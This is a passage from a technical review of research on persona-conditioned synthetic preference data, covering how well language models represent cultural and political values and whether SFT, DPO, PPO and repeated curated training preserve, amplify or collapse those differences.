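Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) left fewer of these decisions to the model in *PERSONA*. They began with census microdata, which records real combinations of characteristics such as age, income and education. They then sampled personality traits from published probabilities and picked core values from a list they compiled by hand. This produced 1,586 profiles of imaginary Americans.

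But GPT-4 still filled in the open-ended parts, such as lifestyle, and removed about 8.5% of the profiles because they seemed inconsistent. Some of those profiles may have described unusual but possible people. Li and colleagues based their tabular personas on PERSONA's method, so starting from census data doesn't prevent drift later. PERSONA's sampled values may reduce that drift.

GPT-4 also wrote the preference data. For each pair, it answered a question from PRISM without seeing the profile, then rewrote the answer to suit the profile. The dataset marks the rewritten answer as preferred in all 317,200 pairs. When GPT-4 played the persona and judged the pairs, it agreed with this label 96% of the time. This agreement is weak evidence because GPT-4 had also written the answers.

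Castricato and colleagues therefore had 80 people imitate 20 of the personas and choose between answers. GPT-4's choices agreed well with theirs, with scores mostly between 0.6 and 0.8 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. But the participants, like GPT-4, were only imitating the personas. If they share GPT-4's stereotype of an elderly farmer, they will agree with it about what the farmer prefers, even if real elderly farmers prefer something else.

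### When the moderates disappear

The drift that Li and colleagues found mostly favours progressive values, which fits the usual account of model defaults. Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, found a drift in another direction. They based 1,238 agents on World Values Survey respondents and assigned each a high, medium or low position on both Inglehart-Welzel dimensions. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma-4-E4B then played the agents in nearly 4,000 conversations about topics such as water limits for farmers and unemployment benefits. Another model judged which values each agent expressed.

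Under the strict measure, which required an agent to lean clearly towards its assigned values, GPT-4o's and Gemini's agents were each faithful in their first two conversations only 44% of the time, and Gemma's were faithful 32% of the time. The agents were stable after that, with 1.9% of GPT-4o's, 3.9% of Gemini's and 6.4% of Gemma's drifting over later conversations on the same measure.

The population as a whole still ended up with the wrong values:

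| Agents' values | Assigned | GPT-4o | Gemini | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate on both dimensions | 19.8% | 13.0% | 7.7% | 6.6% |
| Traditional and survival | 10.3% | 18.4% | 37.2% | 39.2% |

These figures are compatible with the low drift because they compare the agents' final values with the assigned ones, while drift was measured from the values the agents expressed in their first two conversations. Most of the distortion must therefore have been there from the beginning, and a developer who checked only whether the agents remained consistent would have missed it.

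The largest shift was from agents with traditional but otherwise moderate values to agents with traditional and survival values. Some rare secular combinations also became more common, so the population didn't simply become more conservative. Moderate positions became less common in both cases.

The choice of topics may explain part of the shift. A conversation about unemployment benefits or fair prices tends to turn to economic security, which survival values emphasise, and a judge could mistake the subject for the speaker's outlook. Even so, the result is a reason not to correct every dataset towards tradition on the assumption that generators always err in the secular direction.

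When Atif and colleagues removed the demographic details and gave the agents only their values, strict faithfulness rose to 71% for GPT-4o and 68% for Gemini, but only to 39% for Gemma. This test used 82 agents chosen to cover the combinations of values evenly, so a different mix of agents may account for some of the gain. The most likely explanation is that a persona's age, job and religion carry associations that compete with the stated values.

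Agents instructed to be persuasive also had higher odds of departing from their assigned values, about five times as high with GPT-4o and three times as high with the other two models. PLURAL also instructs its generators to argue convincingly, but it gives them a definite position to defend, such as not joining a strike, which leaves less room for departure than a general label like "traditional".

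### Asking for a forecast instead of a role

A developer can tell a model to be a particular person or ask it what that person would say. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on 101 questions from the World Values Survey. They tested four models in 13 combinations of language and country, such as Arabic in Jordan and Spanish in Mexico.

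Each question appeared in four versions. One was in the local language with no mention of a country. The others added "I am from Jordan", an instruction to answer as if from Jordan, or the question of how someone from Jordan would answer. The researchers measured the improvement over the model's plain English answer:

$$\text{alignment}=d(B,H)-d(R,H)$$

Here $B$ is the model's plain English answer, $R$ is its answer to the new prompt, $H$ is the distribution of real people's answers, and $d$ is a distance between 0 and 1. A positive number means the new prompt moved the model's answers closer to those people's answers.

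| Prompt | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language only | −0.005 | −0.010 | 0.012 | −0.034 |
| User's country | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.038 | −0.007 |
| Role-play | 0.031 | 0.019 | 0.059 | 0.020 |
| Forecast | 0.073 | 0.019 | 0.075 | 0.034 |

Forecasting worked best for three of the four models, and for Claude it did as well as role-play. The improvements are modest. For GPT-5.4, forecasting closed about a fifth of the initial 0.343 distance from people's answers. Gemini did about as well, but it gave usable answers to only 79% of the forecasting questions.

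Forecasting helped much more on some values than others. It improved GPT-5.4's alignment by 0.187 on questions about religion and science, where Gemini and Qwen also improved most. All the models did relatively well on religiosity. GPT-5.4 and Gemini also improved clearly on work and economic conditions, and Qwen on gender and social inclusion. Questions about trust in institutions and democracy remained difficult. GPT-5.4 predicted far more trust than Indians reported, and failed to predict the high level of trust that people in China reported.

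Countries followed the same pattern. Jordan, Egypt, India and China were among those where forecasting helped most, while it helped little in the United States, Britain and Canada. In those three countries, Qwen's forecasts were further from people's answers than its plain English answers were. The models seem to capture the well-known contrasts between countries but not the finer ones. Consistent with this, *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and Fagni, 2026) found no clear overall benefit from detailed personas in more than 70,000 tests on American survey data. Most answers hardly changed, and errors increased mainly on a few questions and for underrepresented groups.

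The alignment measure can give the best score to the least popular answer, which matters for preference data. Each model gave one answer per question and prompt, and the researchers compared it with a whole population's answers. Suppose 40% of people agree with a statement, 20% are neutral and 40% disagree. The neutral answer is at a distance of 0.4 from the population and the other two are at 0.5, so the neutral answer scores best even though the fewest people hold it. A forecast that scores well may therefore fall in the middle of a divided country without representing either side. A developer could instead ask the model to forecast the percentage who hold each view and then write triplets in those proportions, but Wedgwood and colleagues did not test this.

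Changing only the language had almost no effect or made the answers slightly worse. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial explanation. It tested 13 open models on moral problems in six languages and found that their verdicts varied a good deal between languages. But an analysis of one Qwen model's reasoning found that it weighed consequences most heavily in five of the six languages and almost never appealed to divine commands in any of them. Models also agreed most with native speakers' judgements in English and least in Hindi. So the traditional replies that some models write in Hindi may add variety, but they are not reliable evidence of what Hindi speakers value.

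### How much depends on the choice of generator

Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, tested whether some models respond to personas more than others. They gave 15 models 100 short persona descriptions and a moral questionnaire with 30 items, each on a scale from 0 to 5, and repeated every item ten times. Susceptibility is the standard deviation of a model's average answers across personas, averaged over the items:

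$$S=\frac{1}{30}\sum_{q=1}^{30}\sqrt{\frac{1}{100}\sum_{p=1}^{100}(\mu_{pq}-\bar\mu_q)^2}$$

Here $\mu_{pq}$ is the model's average answer to item $q$ as persona $p$, and $\bar\mu_q$ is the average over all personas. Scores ranged from 0.66 to 1.04, with Gemini 2.5 Flash the most susceptible, so changing the persona typically moved an answer by between two-thirds of a point and one point. The model's developer had no clear effect on the score.

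This is good evidence that personas in general change the values models express. It doesn't show that the changes were accurate, since a caricature would also score high. Still, it suggests that a developer whose personas have too little effect will gain more by rewriting the prompt than by switching generators.

The models differed far more in consistency. When answering the same item repeatedly as the same persona, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was about 33 times as consistent as the least consistent models. Its answers varied by about 0.01 points, compared with 0.3 points for Grok 4. These figures were measured at a temperature of 0.1, and the models tested at higher temperatures became less consistent. A consistent generator makes it easier to keep one person's views stable across several triplets, but it also repeats any mistake about that person.

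### Stating the values instead of the group

The problems with demographic personas suggest describing a person's values instead of their demographics. Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, compared the two kinds of persona in ten countries with models from five families, including GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4. They turned respondents' answers to the questions behind the Inglehart-Welzel map into short descriptions, which the models used to predict answers to other questions in the World Values Survey.

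Descriptions of values gave more accurate national averages than demographic descriptions or country names for most combinations of model and country. The improvement was largest for countries that are rare in training data, such as Ghana. Adding nationality to the value descriptions helped only a little. This agrees with Atif and colleagues' results after removing demographics, and with PLURAL's advantage over PersonaHub's invented Indian personas.

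The test was fairly easy in one respect, because the descriptions and the test questions came from the same survey. For example, how important God is to someone predicts their other answers about religion well. The simulated answers remained less varied than real ones. Abels and colleagues corrected this by spreading out the probabilities of the answer options while keeping the average answer the same. That works for a scale from 1 to 10, but it has no equivalent for a paragraph of advice.

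*When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2026) suggests why personas help with some questions and not others. If nearly everyone agrees, a model's default is probably already the majority answer, and a persona can only move it away from that answer. If people are divided, the model needs to know something about the person to predict their answer. On this reasoning, a developer should use personas only for divisive subjects and choose the details to suit each one. For a reply about grief, for example, the mourner's religion matters but their income probably doesn't.

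The most reliable instruction for a data pipeline is therefore a specific position or value with few demographic details, ideally one that a real person stated. It should work best for religion and tradition, where models respond strongly and represent the differences between groups accurately. Forecasts are a reasonable substitute for missing survey answers about religion or work in countries whose values differ visibly from the model's defaults. They are unreliable for trust and democracy, and for differences between similar countries. A country name, a party label or a change of language is not enough for any of these values. Negatively correlated sampling avoids group labels, but it does not show how many people hold each value.

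Even the best of these instructions may work less well for generating preference data than for answering surveys. Most of the experiments had models choose from a list of answers, which is easier than writing advice that a person with those values would want. A model may predict a view correctly but soften it when arguing for it, as PLURAL's generators may have done with less egalitarian views about gender. In the conversations that Atif and colleagues studied, models had to express values in their own words, and more than half of the agents failed to do so clearly.

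## Whether value differences in the data survive training

A dataset with many values is only useful if the trained model learns them in roughly the right proportions. Training can distort the proportions in two ways. Amplification means the trained model leans further towards the majority view than its data does. Compression means differences between groups shrink, so that a model trained on Brazilian data and one trained on Japanese data give much the same advice.

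Three studies have measured these effects. All of them used small open models, with at most 8 billion parameters in the results described here.

### How early a model takes on values

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked models' values by asking the same questions at many points during training. They took 550 questions from PRISM, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration, abortion and religion. A model answered each question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probabilities that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 92%.

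Averaging these probabilities over all the prompts $x$ and answers $y$ on a topic $T$ gives the model's stance distribution, which has one number for each stance $s$:

$$v(T)_s=\text{mean}_{x,y}\;p(s\mid x,y,T)$$

Drift magnitude is the change in one of these numbers over a stage of training:

$$M_s=v_{\text{after}}(T)_s-v_{\text{before}}(T)_s$$

If the average probability of support for immigration rises from 0.30 to 0.45, the drift magnitude for support is 0.15.

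Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families on either WildChat or Alpaca, two popular SFT datasets. WildChat contains real people's conversations with GPT-3.5, while Alpaca contains tasks and answers that another OpenAI model wrote, starting from 175 human examples. On immigration, training on WildChat raised the smaller Llama's neutral share by 0.38, and the share was close to its peak after 9% of the training steps. Training on Alpaca barely changed the same model's neutral share but raised its support share by 0.15.

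The datasets themselves differ in the same way. Among the examples related to the test questions, 72% of WildChat's were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. In a sample of WildChat's neutral conversations, 62% were refusals rather than balanced answers.

Neither dataset was meant to teach values, and models wrote the answers in both. This looks like a fairly direct case of SFT passing a generator's tendencies to another model. The datasets also differ in size and in the questions people asked, so the generators may not explain the whole contrast.

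### Why ordinary preference pairs teach style

Bhatia and colleagues then continued training on two widely used preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. They compared DPO with two other methods.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) first trains a separate reward model to predict which response people prefer. The language model then writes its own responses, and training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

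Here $r$ is the predicted reward and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the model's response probabilities have moved from those of the SFT model. The second term penalizes this movement.

Simple preference optimization (SimPO) resembles DPO but has no reference model. It scores a response by its log-probability divided by its length $|y|$, and the preferred response has to win by a margin $\gamma$:

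$$L=-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\right)$$

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that preference training caused minimal or no drift. This fits DPO best, which changed no stance by more than 0.13 in their UltraFeedback results for abortion, immigration and climate change. SimPO raised support for climate action by 0.27 and PPO by 0.20, both more than Alpaca had raised support for immigration. "Minimal" is therefore a little strong, although the overall pattern from SFT remained.

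They attribute this to the small value gap in these datasets, which they measured as the distance between the stance distributions of the preferred and dispreferred responses. The gap was very small for most pairs in both datasets, and the responses differed mainly in length, tone and writing style.

The DPO loss shows why this matters. As a simplification, suppose a response's score depends on two features, its value position $v$ (0 for secular, 1 for religious) and its style $u$:

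$$s(y)=a\,v(y)+b\,u(y)$$

Training adjusts $a$ and $b$, which both start at zero. The slope of the loss for one triplet determines the size of each adjustment:

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}=\sigma\bigl(s(y_l)-s(y_w)\bigr)\,\bigl(v(y_w)-v(y_l)\bigr)$$

The formula for $b$ is the same, with $u$ in place of $v$. At the start, the first factor is 0.5. If the responses differ by 1 in style but only 0.05 in values, the first adjustment to $b$ is 20 times as large as the first adjustment to $a$. If they don't differ in values, the triplet has no effect on $a$, however many times it appears.

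### What changed when the gap was wider

To test their explanation, Bhatia and colleagues built a preference dataset with a large value gap. They took 9,453 prompts from UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF on the 11 topics. They had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which they chose because it rarely refused, answer each prompt twice, once with instructions to take a strong position in favour of a value and once with instructions to take a strong position against it. They made two versions of the dataset, one in which the supportive answer was always preferred and one in which the opposing answer was.

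The table shows how far each method moved the smaller Llama, after SFT on WildChat, towards the preferred stance.

| Topic | Preferred stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | Support | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| | Oppose | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| Abortion | Support | −0.01 | 0.84 | 0.43 |
| | Oppose | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Climate action | Support | 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| | Oppose | 0.04 | 0.57 | 0.02 |
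| Religion | Support | 0.01 | 0.43 | 0.09 |
| | Oppose | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.00 |

DPO can clearly change a model's values when the paired responses differ in values. This is encouraging for survey grounding, since PLURAL's method requires the two responses to take opposite sides. Consistent with this, Zhang and colleagues also got much better results from DPO when one model wrote the candidate responses together.

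Bhatia and colleagues add that DPO strengthens a stance the SFT model already has but moves the model only partway towards one it lacks. DPO could be expected to do this because it changes probabilities relative to the reference model. If training multiplies the odds of an opposing answer by ten, a model that started at 20% reaches 71%, while one that started at 2% reaches only 17%. The evidence is mixed, though. A small Qwen model fits this pattern on immigration, where support rose by 0.56 and opposition by only 0.16, but the Llama model does not fit it on abortion or climate action, where opposition rose more than support.

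DPO's larger effect may come partly from larger updates during training, which weakens the comparison between methods. The researchers used the settings that earlier work recommended for each method, and DPO's learning rate was 20 times that of PPO and SimPO.

PPO's apparently small effect on values also depended on the starting model. After SFT on Alpaca, PPO raised opposition to immigration by 0.37 and opposition to religion by 0.50, more than DPO did in either case. *Value Drifts* gives identical drift magnitudes for a Llama and a Qwen model here, presumably a copying error, so it's unclear which model the figures describe. For either model, they conflict with a general rule that PPO preserves the values from SFT.

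The new data was also generated by a model, Qwen, whose defaults may have affected it. In one published pair about abortion, the supportive answer refers to "Pro-choice advocates, like myself", while the visible part of the opposing answer describes opponents in the third person. In another pair, the answer that should oppose climate action recommends "balanced approaches". Qwen wrote two different positions as instructed, but it seems to have expressed one more firmly than the other.

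### When 70% becomes 97%

Real datasets usually contain a mixture of views. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu et al., 2026) tested what training does to that mixture. The study compared Democrats with Republicans, college graduates with people with at most a high school education, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else. It used multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys, keeping only those on which the two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale.

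GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote half of the questions in 25 ways each to make the training data. Across 11 versions of the data, the share of answers from the first group ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points. The other half of the questions were kept out of training to test whether a leaning spread to new subjects.

Three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters then went through five training paths, all starting with SFT. One path stopped there, one added DPO, one added GRPO, and two added both, in opposite orders. Only the last stage of each path used the mixture under test, and any earlier stages used balanced data.

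Let $n_1$ and $n_2$ be the numbers of questions on which the model's answer matches the first and second group's most common answer. The agreement score for a mixture with share $p$ from the first group is

$$\text{Agr}(p)=\frac{n_1}{n_1+n_2}$$

A score of 0.5 means that the model sides with the groups equally often. The amplification score measures how much further the model leans than its data:

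$$\text{Amp}(p)=\begin{cases}\text{Agr}(p)-p & \text{if } p>0.5\\ p-\text{Agr}(p) & \text{if } p<0.5\end{cases}$$

In one case, 70% of the preferred answers in the DPO data came from college graduates and 30% from the less educated group. Llama-3.1-8B ended with an agreement score of 0.97, so it almost never gave the answers the less educated group preferred. Its amplification score was $0.97-0.70=0.27$, close to the maximum of 0.30. Amplification was much smaller for another 70:30 mixture, with evangelical Protestants as the larger group and GRPO as the last stage. The agreement score there was 0.73, for an amplification score of 0.03.

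Averaging the published scores over the three models and three pairs of groups gives these results, in percentage points:

| Training path | Questions covered in training | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 15.4 | −5.0 |
| SFT, DPO | 16.5 | −6.6 |
| SFT, GRPO | 8.9 | −7.7 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | 4.4 | −10.3 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | 12.9 | −8.8 |

On this scale, a model that always sided with the larger group would score 25, and one that stayed neutral whatever the mixture would score −25. On questions covered in training, SFT and DPO therefore came much closer to always siding with the majority than to answering in proportion to the mixture. On new questions, the models leaned in the same direction as the data but less strongly, so the same training run can amplify a majority on familiar subjects and dilute it on others.

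The training path that ended with DPO and then GRPO came closest to reproducing the mixture, but this may be partly luck. After DPO, a model is so confident that its answers to a prompt are often identical, which leaves GRPO no reward differences to learn from. The model may therefore have stopped about halfway between neutral and winner-takes-all.

### How much of the amplification is real?

Some of the amplification comes from how Liu and colleagues scored the answers. They recorded only the option the model gave the highest probability. A model that had learned the 70:30 split perfectly would give the majority's answer a probability of 70% on every question, but it would get the maximum amplification score because that answer would be recorded every time.

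The researchers recognised this problem and recalculated agreement from the models' full probabilities. Amplification remained on average but shrank on all five paths, most for SFT. The new score is also flawed, because it measures distance to the groups' real survey answers, which are often similar. Suppose one group splits 55:45 on a yes-or-no question and the other splits 45:55. A model that exactly copies a 70:30 split in its training data is closer to the first group by the full distance between the groups, so it again gets the maximum score.

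Other evidence also counts against DPO. Its loss favours extreme odds when preferences on the same prompt split 70:30, and on balanced data, models that went through DPO were much more confident in their answers than models that had only SFT. But if the developer sets a low temperature, users tend to see the model's most probable answer, so the distinction may matter little to them.

A bigger concern is that the models apparently learned, at least in part, to choose high or low numbers, and may not have learned opinions at all. When the researchers reversed the order of the answer options, the effect of the mixture mostly reversed too. Replacing the option numbers with letters weakened the effect considerably on paths with a later stage. Nobody has run the same experiment on advice written in full sentences, which has no option numbers.

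The pattern still appeared when training began from instruction-tuned models, and when the data included five times as many exam questions as opinions.

Reasoning before answering reduced amplification. GPT-5.4 wrote a short justification for each answer in the SFT and DPO data, and the trained models wrote their own before choosing. Their agreement scores then stayed close to the proportions in the data. The models were still almost certain of each answer after reasoning, so the improvement came from agreeing with different groups on different questions, and a person who asked about one subject would still get only one side of it.

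### Balanced data can preserve a leaning

Balanced preference data may not correct a model that already leans one way. Liu and colleagues ran DPO on balanced data with Llama models that SFT had given political leanings, and each model stayed close to where it started. The models' initial leanings ranged from wholly Republican to almost wholly Democratic.

This follows from the loss. Let $\Delta$ be the Democratic answer's score minus the Republican answer's score. With equal numbers of triplets on each side, the average loss is

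$$L=-\tfrac12\log\sigma(\Delta)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

For balanced triplets, the loss is lowest at $\Delta=0$. DPO starts there because scores measure change from the reference model, so these triplets don't push the model away from it. SFT instead fits the probabilities in the data directly, so a second round of SFT on a roughly even mixture removed all of the leanings.

The same reasoning predicts how lopsided the DPO data must be to produce equal odds. If the reference model favours Republican answers by 99 to 1, then with the experiment's $\beta$ of 0.1, equal odds require $\Delta=0.1\times\ln 99$, or about 0.46. This means the Democratic answer is preferred in $\sigma(0.46)$, or 61%, of the triplets. In the experiment, the model with wholly Republican training still favoured Republican answers when the Democratic share was 60%, became roughly neutral at 70% and favoured Democratic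 answers at 80%.

So the developer has to know which way the model currently leans and has a fairly narrow range to aim for. Paths that combined DPO and GRPO were even harder to correct. When DPO came before GRPO, 4 of the 11 Llama models did not reach equal agreement under any final mixture.

An even split between secular and religious preferences in synthetic data therefore does not guarantee an even-handed model. If the model first learned from a secular generator's answers through SFT, it may keep that secular outlook even after DPO on balanced data.

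### Values in answers that contain no opinions

The data discussed so far at least mentions the subjects on which values differ. Liu and colleagues also tested distillation, in which a student model trains on a teacher model's answers, using tasks unrelated to opinions.

They chose pairs of Llama-3.1-8B teachers with opposite leanings, such as one closer to Democrats and one closer to Republicans. Each teacher answered 5,000 questions from each of three datasets: WinoGrande, which asks which of two words completes a sentence; MMLU, a set of exam questions; and GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. A separate student trained on each set of answers. The preference gap is the difference in agreement between students of opposite teachers:

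$$\Delta_{\text{pref}}=\text{Agr}(\text{student}^+)-\text{Agr}(\text{student}^-)$$

If nothing carried over, this gap would be about zero. In percentage points, the averages were:

| Models | Questions covered in the teachers' training | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 62.8 | 29.2 |
| OLMo-2-1B students | 5.6 | 3.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B students | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B students | 1.5 | 1.0 |

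The students took on their teachers' preferences, but the gap between students was only about 2% to 9% of the gap between their teachers on the covered questions. In the earlier experiments, changing the random seed could shift an agreement score by several points, so a gap this small in one pair of students would mean little. The result is more convincing because it is an average over 45 pairs per student model, and the average gap was positive for every dataset, pair of groups and training path.

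A habit of choosing certain option numbers might again explain the transfer with WinoGrande, where some opposite teachers differed by up to 65 points in how often they chose "1". But it can't easily explain the transfer with MMLU, where the options have letters and the teachers chose them at similar rates, or with GSM8K, where the teachers wrote out their solutions.

These teachers had just been trained on opinion data, and their leanings were probably far stronger than an ordinary chatbot's. Even so, developers who check synthetic data for values by reading it may miss some of the generator's influence. Removing every triplet about religion or politics would not necessarily eliminate that influence, because the remaining arithmetic triplets could still carry a small part of it.

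### Five countries' models become alike

In Liu and colleagues' experiments, one model learned from a mixture of groups. PLURAL instead trained a separate model for each country, which should make differences between groups easier to keep. Agarwal and colleagues checked how much of the difference between countries remained, first in the data and then in the models.

A simple classifier identified which of five countries a respondent came from with 89% accuracy using the survey answers and 78% using the triplets, compared with 20% by chance. For the triplets, each respondent's values were represented by the average difference between the embeddings of the preferred and dispreferred responses. This partly removes details that both responses share, such as a place name, but not a cultural detail that appears in only one of them. The 78% may therefore partly reflect such details as well as values.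 Still, the triplets clearly contained information that distinguished the countries.

The trained models were much harder to tell apart. Agarwal and colleagues took every pair of countries and averaged the difference between their GLOBE scores over the nine dimensions. They then did the same for the models:

$$\text{share kept}=\frac{\text{average distance between models}}{\text{average distance between countries}}=\frac{0.089}{0.494}\approx 18\%$$

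In other words, two countries typically differed by about half a point on the seven-point scale, while their two models differed by less than a tenth of a point. Using SFT on the preferred responses instead of DPO raised the share from 18% to 23% after one pass through the data, and to 30% after two. Agarwal and colleagues did not report a second pass of DPO, so the one-pass results are the fairest comparison.

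These figures also help show whether the models learned their own country's values or a general shift that suited all five, which the earlier error results left open. Training reduced the Indian model's error by 0.36 points. Because the error is an average distance, scoring another country's model against India's profile could change the error by no more than the distance between the two models. If the Indian model's distance from the others was about average, that limit is 0.09 points, so roughly three-quarters of India's improvement would have appeared even with another country's data.

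The 18% compares the models with middle managers' scores from a different survey, while the training data came from the general public, so it does not measure training losses alone. If the public in these countries differed less than the managers did, even perfect training could not have kept all of the managers' differences. A better comparison would score PLURAL's preferred responses on the same scale as the models' answers.

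### Generator or training method?

The generator and the way the developer samples from it are mainly responsible for missing value differences when all the candidate replies express the default values, as they did in most of the sets that Zhang and colleagues sampled independently. No loss function can recover a contrast that is missing from the data.

PLURAL's data contained differences between countries, and most of the loss appeared later. Switching from DPO to two passes of SFT recovered 12 of the 82 missing percentage points, so the training method and the amount of training account for at least that much. The other 70 points could come from training, from arguments that the generators repeated across countries, or from the mismatch between managers and the public, but these causes can't be separated using Agarwal and colleagues' figures.

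Some of the effect attributed to the training method may also come from an earlier generator. DPO tends to preserve the values of the reference model it starts from, and that model often acquired them during SFT on text written by other models. If a model's values change little after DPO, they may still reflect the defaults of the model that generated the SFT data.

A cleaner test would use SFT and DPO to train models on data from each of two generators with different defaults, and score the data and the trained models on the same scale. It would also need larger models, which may retain differences in the data that models of this size lose.

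## Whether repeated training on generated data narrows values

Developers often collect a trained model's replies, keep the ones a judge prefers, train a new model on them and then use that model to generate the next dataset. Distortions that hardly matter in one round, such as slightly amplifying the majority view, could add up over ten rounds.

### Model collapse

Concern about repeated training on generated data began with model collapse, the gradual loss of quality and variety in models that train on other models' output. As Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026) recount in *Technohybridism*, Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that training indiscriminately on generated data makes the tails of the original distribution, its rare outputs, disappear.

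Repeated training on generated data can narrow values by chance alone. If a generator gives a religious reply to one mourner in 1,000, a dataset of 500 replies will contain no religious reply about 61% of the time. A model trained on a dataset without any will probably write such replies even less often, so the next dataset is even less likely to include one. Software can make this narrowing worse. *Break Step* (2026) describes how replies that should vary independently carry a common pattern when they share the same random seed, and a model that trains on its own output learns that pattern.

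In 2024, Gerstgrasser and colleagues reported that developers can avoid collapse by adding synthetic data to the real data instead of replacing it. When each round's output replaces the previous data, a value that disappears in round three is missing from the data for round four. Adding the output instead keeps every original example available, although after nine additions, each the size of the original dataset, the originals make up only a tenth of the pool.

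How well keeping the original data protects values depends on what that data contains. In PRISM and Community Alignment, models wrote all the replies, so keeping the original data would preserve people's choices but not add any human-written replies.

### How selection changes a value's share

Developers usually train on a curated selection of what a model writes, and curation can narrow the output even with unlimited samples and perfect training. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) give a mathematical account of this in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*.

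In round $t$, the model produces output $x$ with probability $p_t(x)$. The developer draws $K$ candidates, and a judge gives each a reward $r(x)$. The judge doesn't always pick the best candidate but picks each with a probability proportional to its weight, $w(x)=e^{r(x)}$. The new model then reproduces the distribution of the selected outputs exactly, so that

$$p_{t+1}(x)=K\,p_t(x)\;\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{w(x)}{w(x)+w(x_2)+\dots+w(x_K)}\right]$$

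The fraction is the chance that $x$ wins against $K-1$ other candidates, $x_2$ to $x_K$. The factor $K$ is there because $x$ could be any of the $K$ candidates. When $K$ is large, the denominator is close to $K$ times the average weight of the model's outputs, and the update simplifies to

$$p_{t+1}(x)=p_t(x)\;\frac{w(x)}{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_t}[w(y)]}$$

Each round therefore multiplies an output's probability by its weight divided by the average weight. Outputs with above-average weights become more common, and those with below-average weights become rarer.

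If the developer uses the same criterion every time, these factors compound. After $T$ rounds, the odds between any two outputs are

$$\frac{p_T(x)}{p_T(y)}=\frac{p_0(x)}{p_0(y)}\;e^{T\,(r(x)-r(y))}$$

Any difference in reward, however small, eventually drives the probability of the lower-scoring output towards zero. If one reply gets 10% more weight than another in each round, its odds relative to the other rise about tenfold in 24 rounds. Ferbach and colleagues proved in 2024 that selecting by a single criterion leads to this collapse.

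Suppose value A is a secular outlook, which 90% of a generator's replies express, and value B is a religious one, which the other 10% express. The judge's criterion gives secular replies twice the weight of religious ones. After one round, the secular share is

$$\frac{2\times 0.9}{2\times 0.9+0.1}=94.7\%$$

After another round it is 97.3%. After ten rounds, only about one reply in 9,000 is religious.

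### When two criteria keep both values

Falahati and colleagues' main result is that alternating between criteria can prevent this. For each selection, the developer uses A's criterion with probability $q$ and B's criterion otherwise. If each criterion doubles the weight of its favoured value, A's share $a$ changes as follows:

$$a_{t+1}=q\,\frac{2a_t}{1+a_t}+(1-q)\,\frac{a_t}{2-a_t}$$

With both criteria used equally, A falls from 90% to 88.3% after one round, 86.4% after two and 69% after ten, and it keeps moving towards 50%.

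The theorem covers a more general case, under these conditions:

- Each criterion has a group of near-best outputs, and the two groups do not overlap.
- The starting model gives both groups some probability.
- Rewards are bounded, and outputs outside the two groups lose probability in every round.
- Each criterion clearly prefers its own group to the other.

The last condition is the most demanding. Let $\kappa_A$ be the most weight that A's criterion can give to B's group, relative to A's own, and let $\kappa_B$ be the reverse. If $q$ lies between $\kappa_A$ and $1-\kappa_B$, neither group dies out, and A's share eventually settles within

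$$\frac{q-\kappa_A}{1-\kappa_A}\;\le\;a\;\le\;\frac{q}{1-\kappa_B}$$

If each criterion gives the option it favours ten times the weight of the other, and the developer uses the criteria equally, A's share ends up between 44% and 56%.

The doubling example falls outside the theorem, because both $\kappa$s are 0.5 and no $q$ lies between 0.5 and 0.5. It is simple enough to solve directly, though. If each criterion multiplies the weight of its favourite by $k$, setting $a_{t+1}=a_t$ gives a resting share of

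$$a^*=\frac{q(k+1)-1}{k-1}$$

as long as $q$ is between $1/(k+1)$ and $k/(k+1)$. Beyond those limits, one value takes over completely.

| Selections that use A's criterion | A's final share, weight doubled | A's final share, weight multiplied by ten |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 80% | 62% |
| 70% | 100% | 74% |
| 80% | 100% | 87% |

Mild preferences are therefore worse for a minority than strong ones. A judge who only slightly prefers religious replies will mostly pick secular ones, because secular replies fill the candidate sets. If 70% of selections follow a mild secular preference and 30% an equally mild religious one, religious replies disappear. This could easily happen, since most people in the five-country YouGov survey were near the balanced middle.

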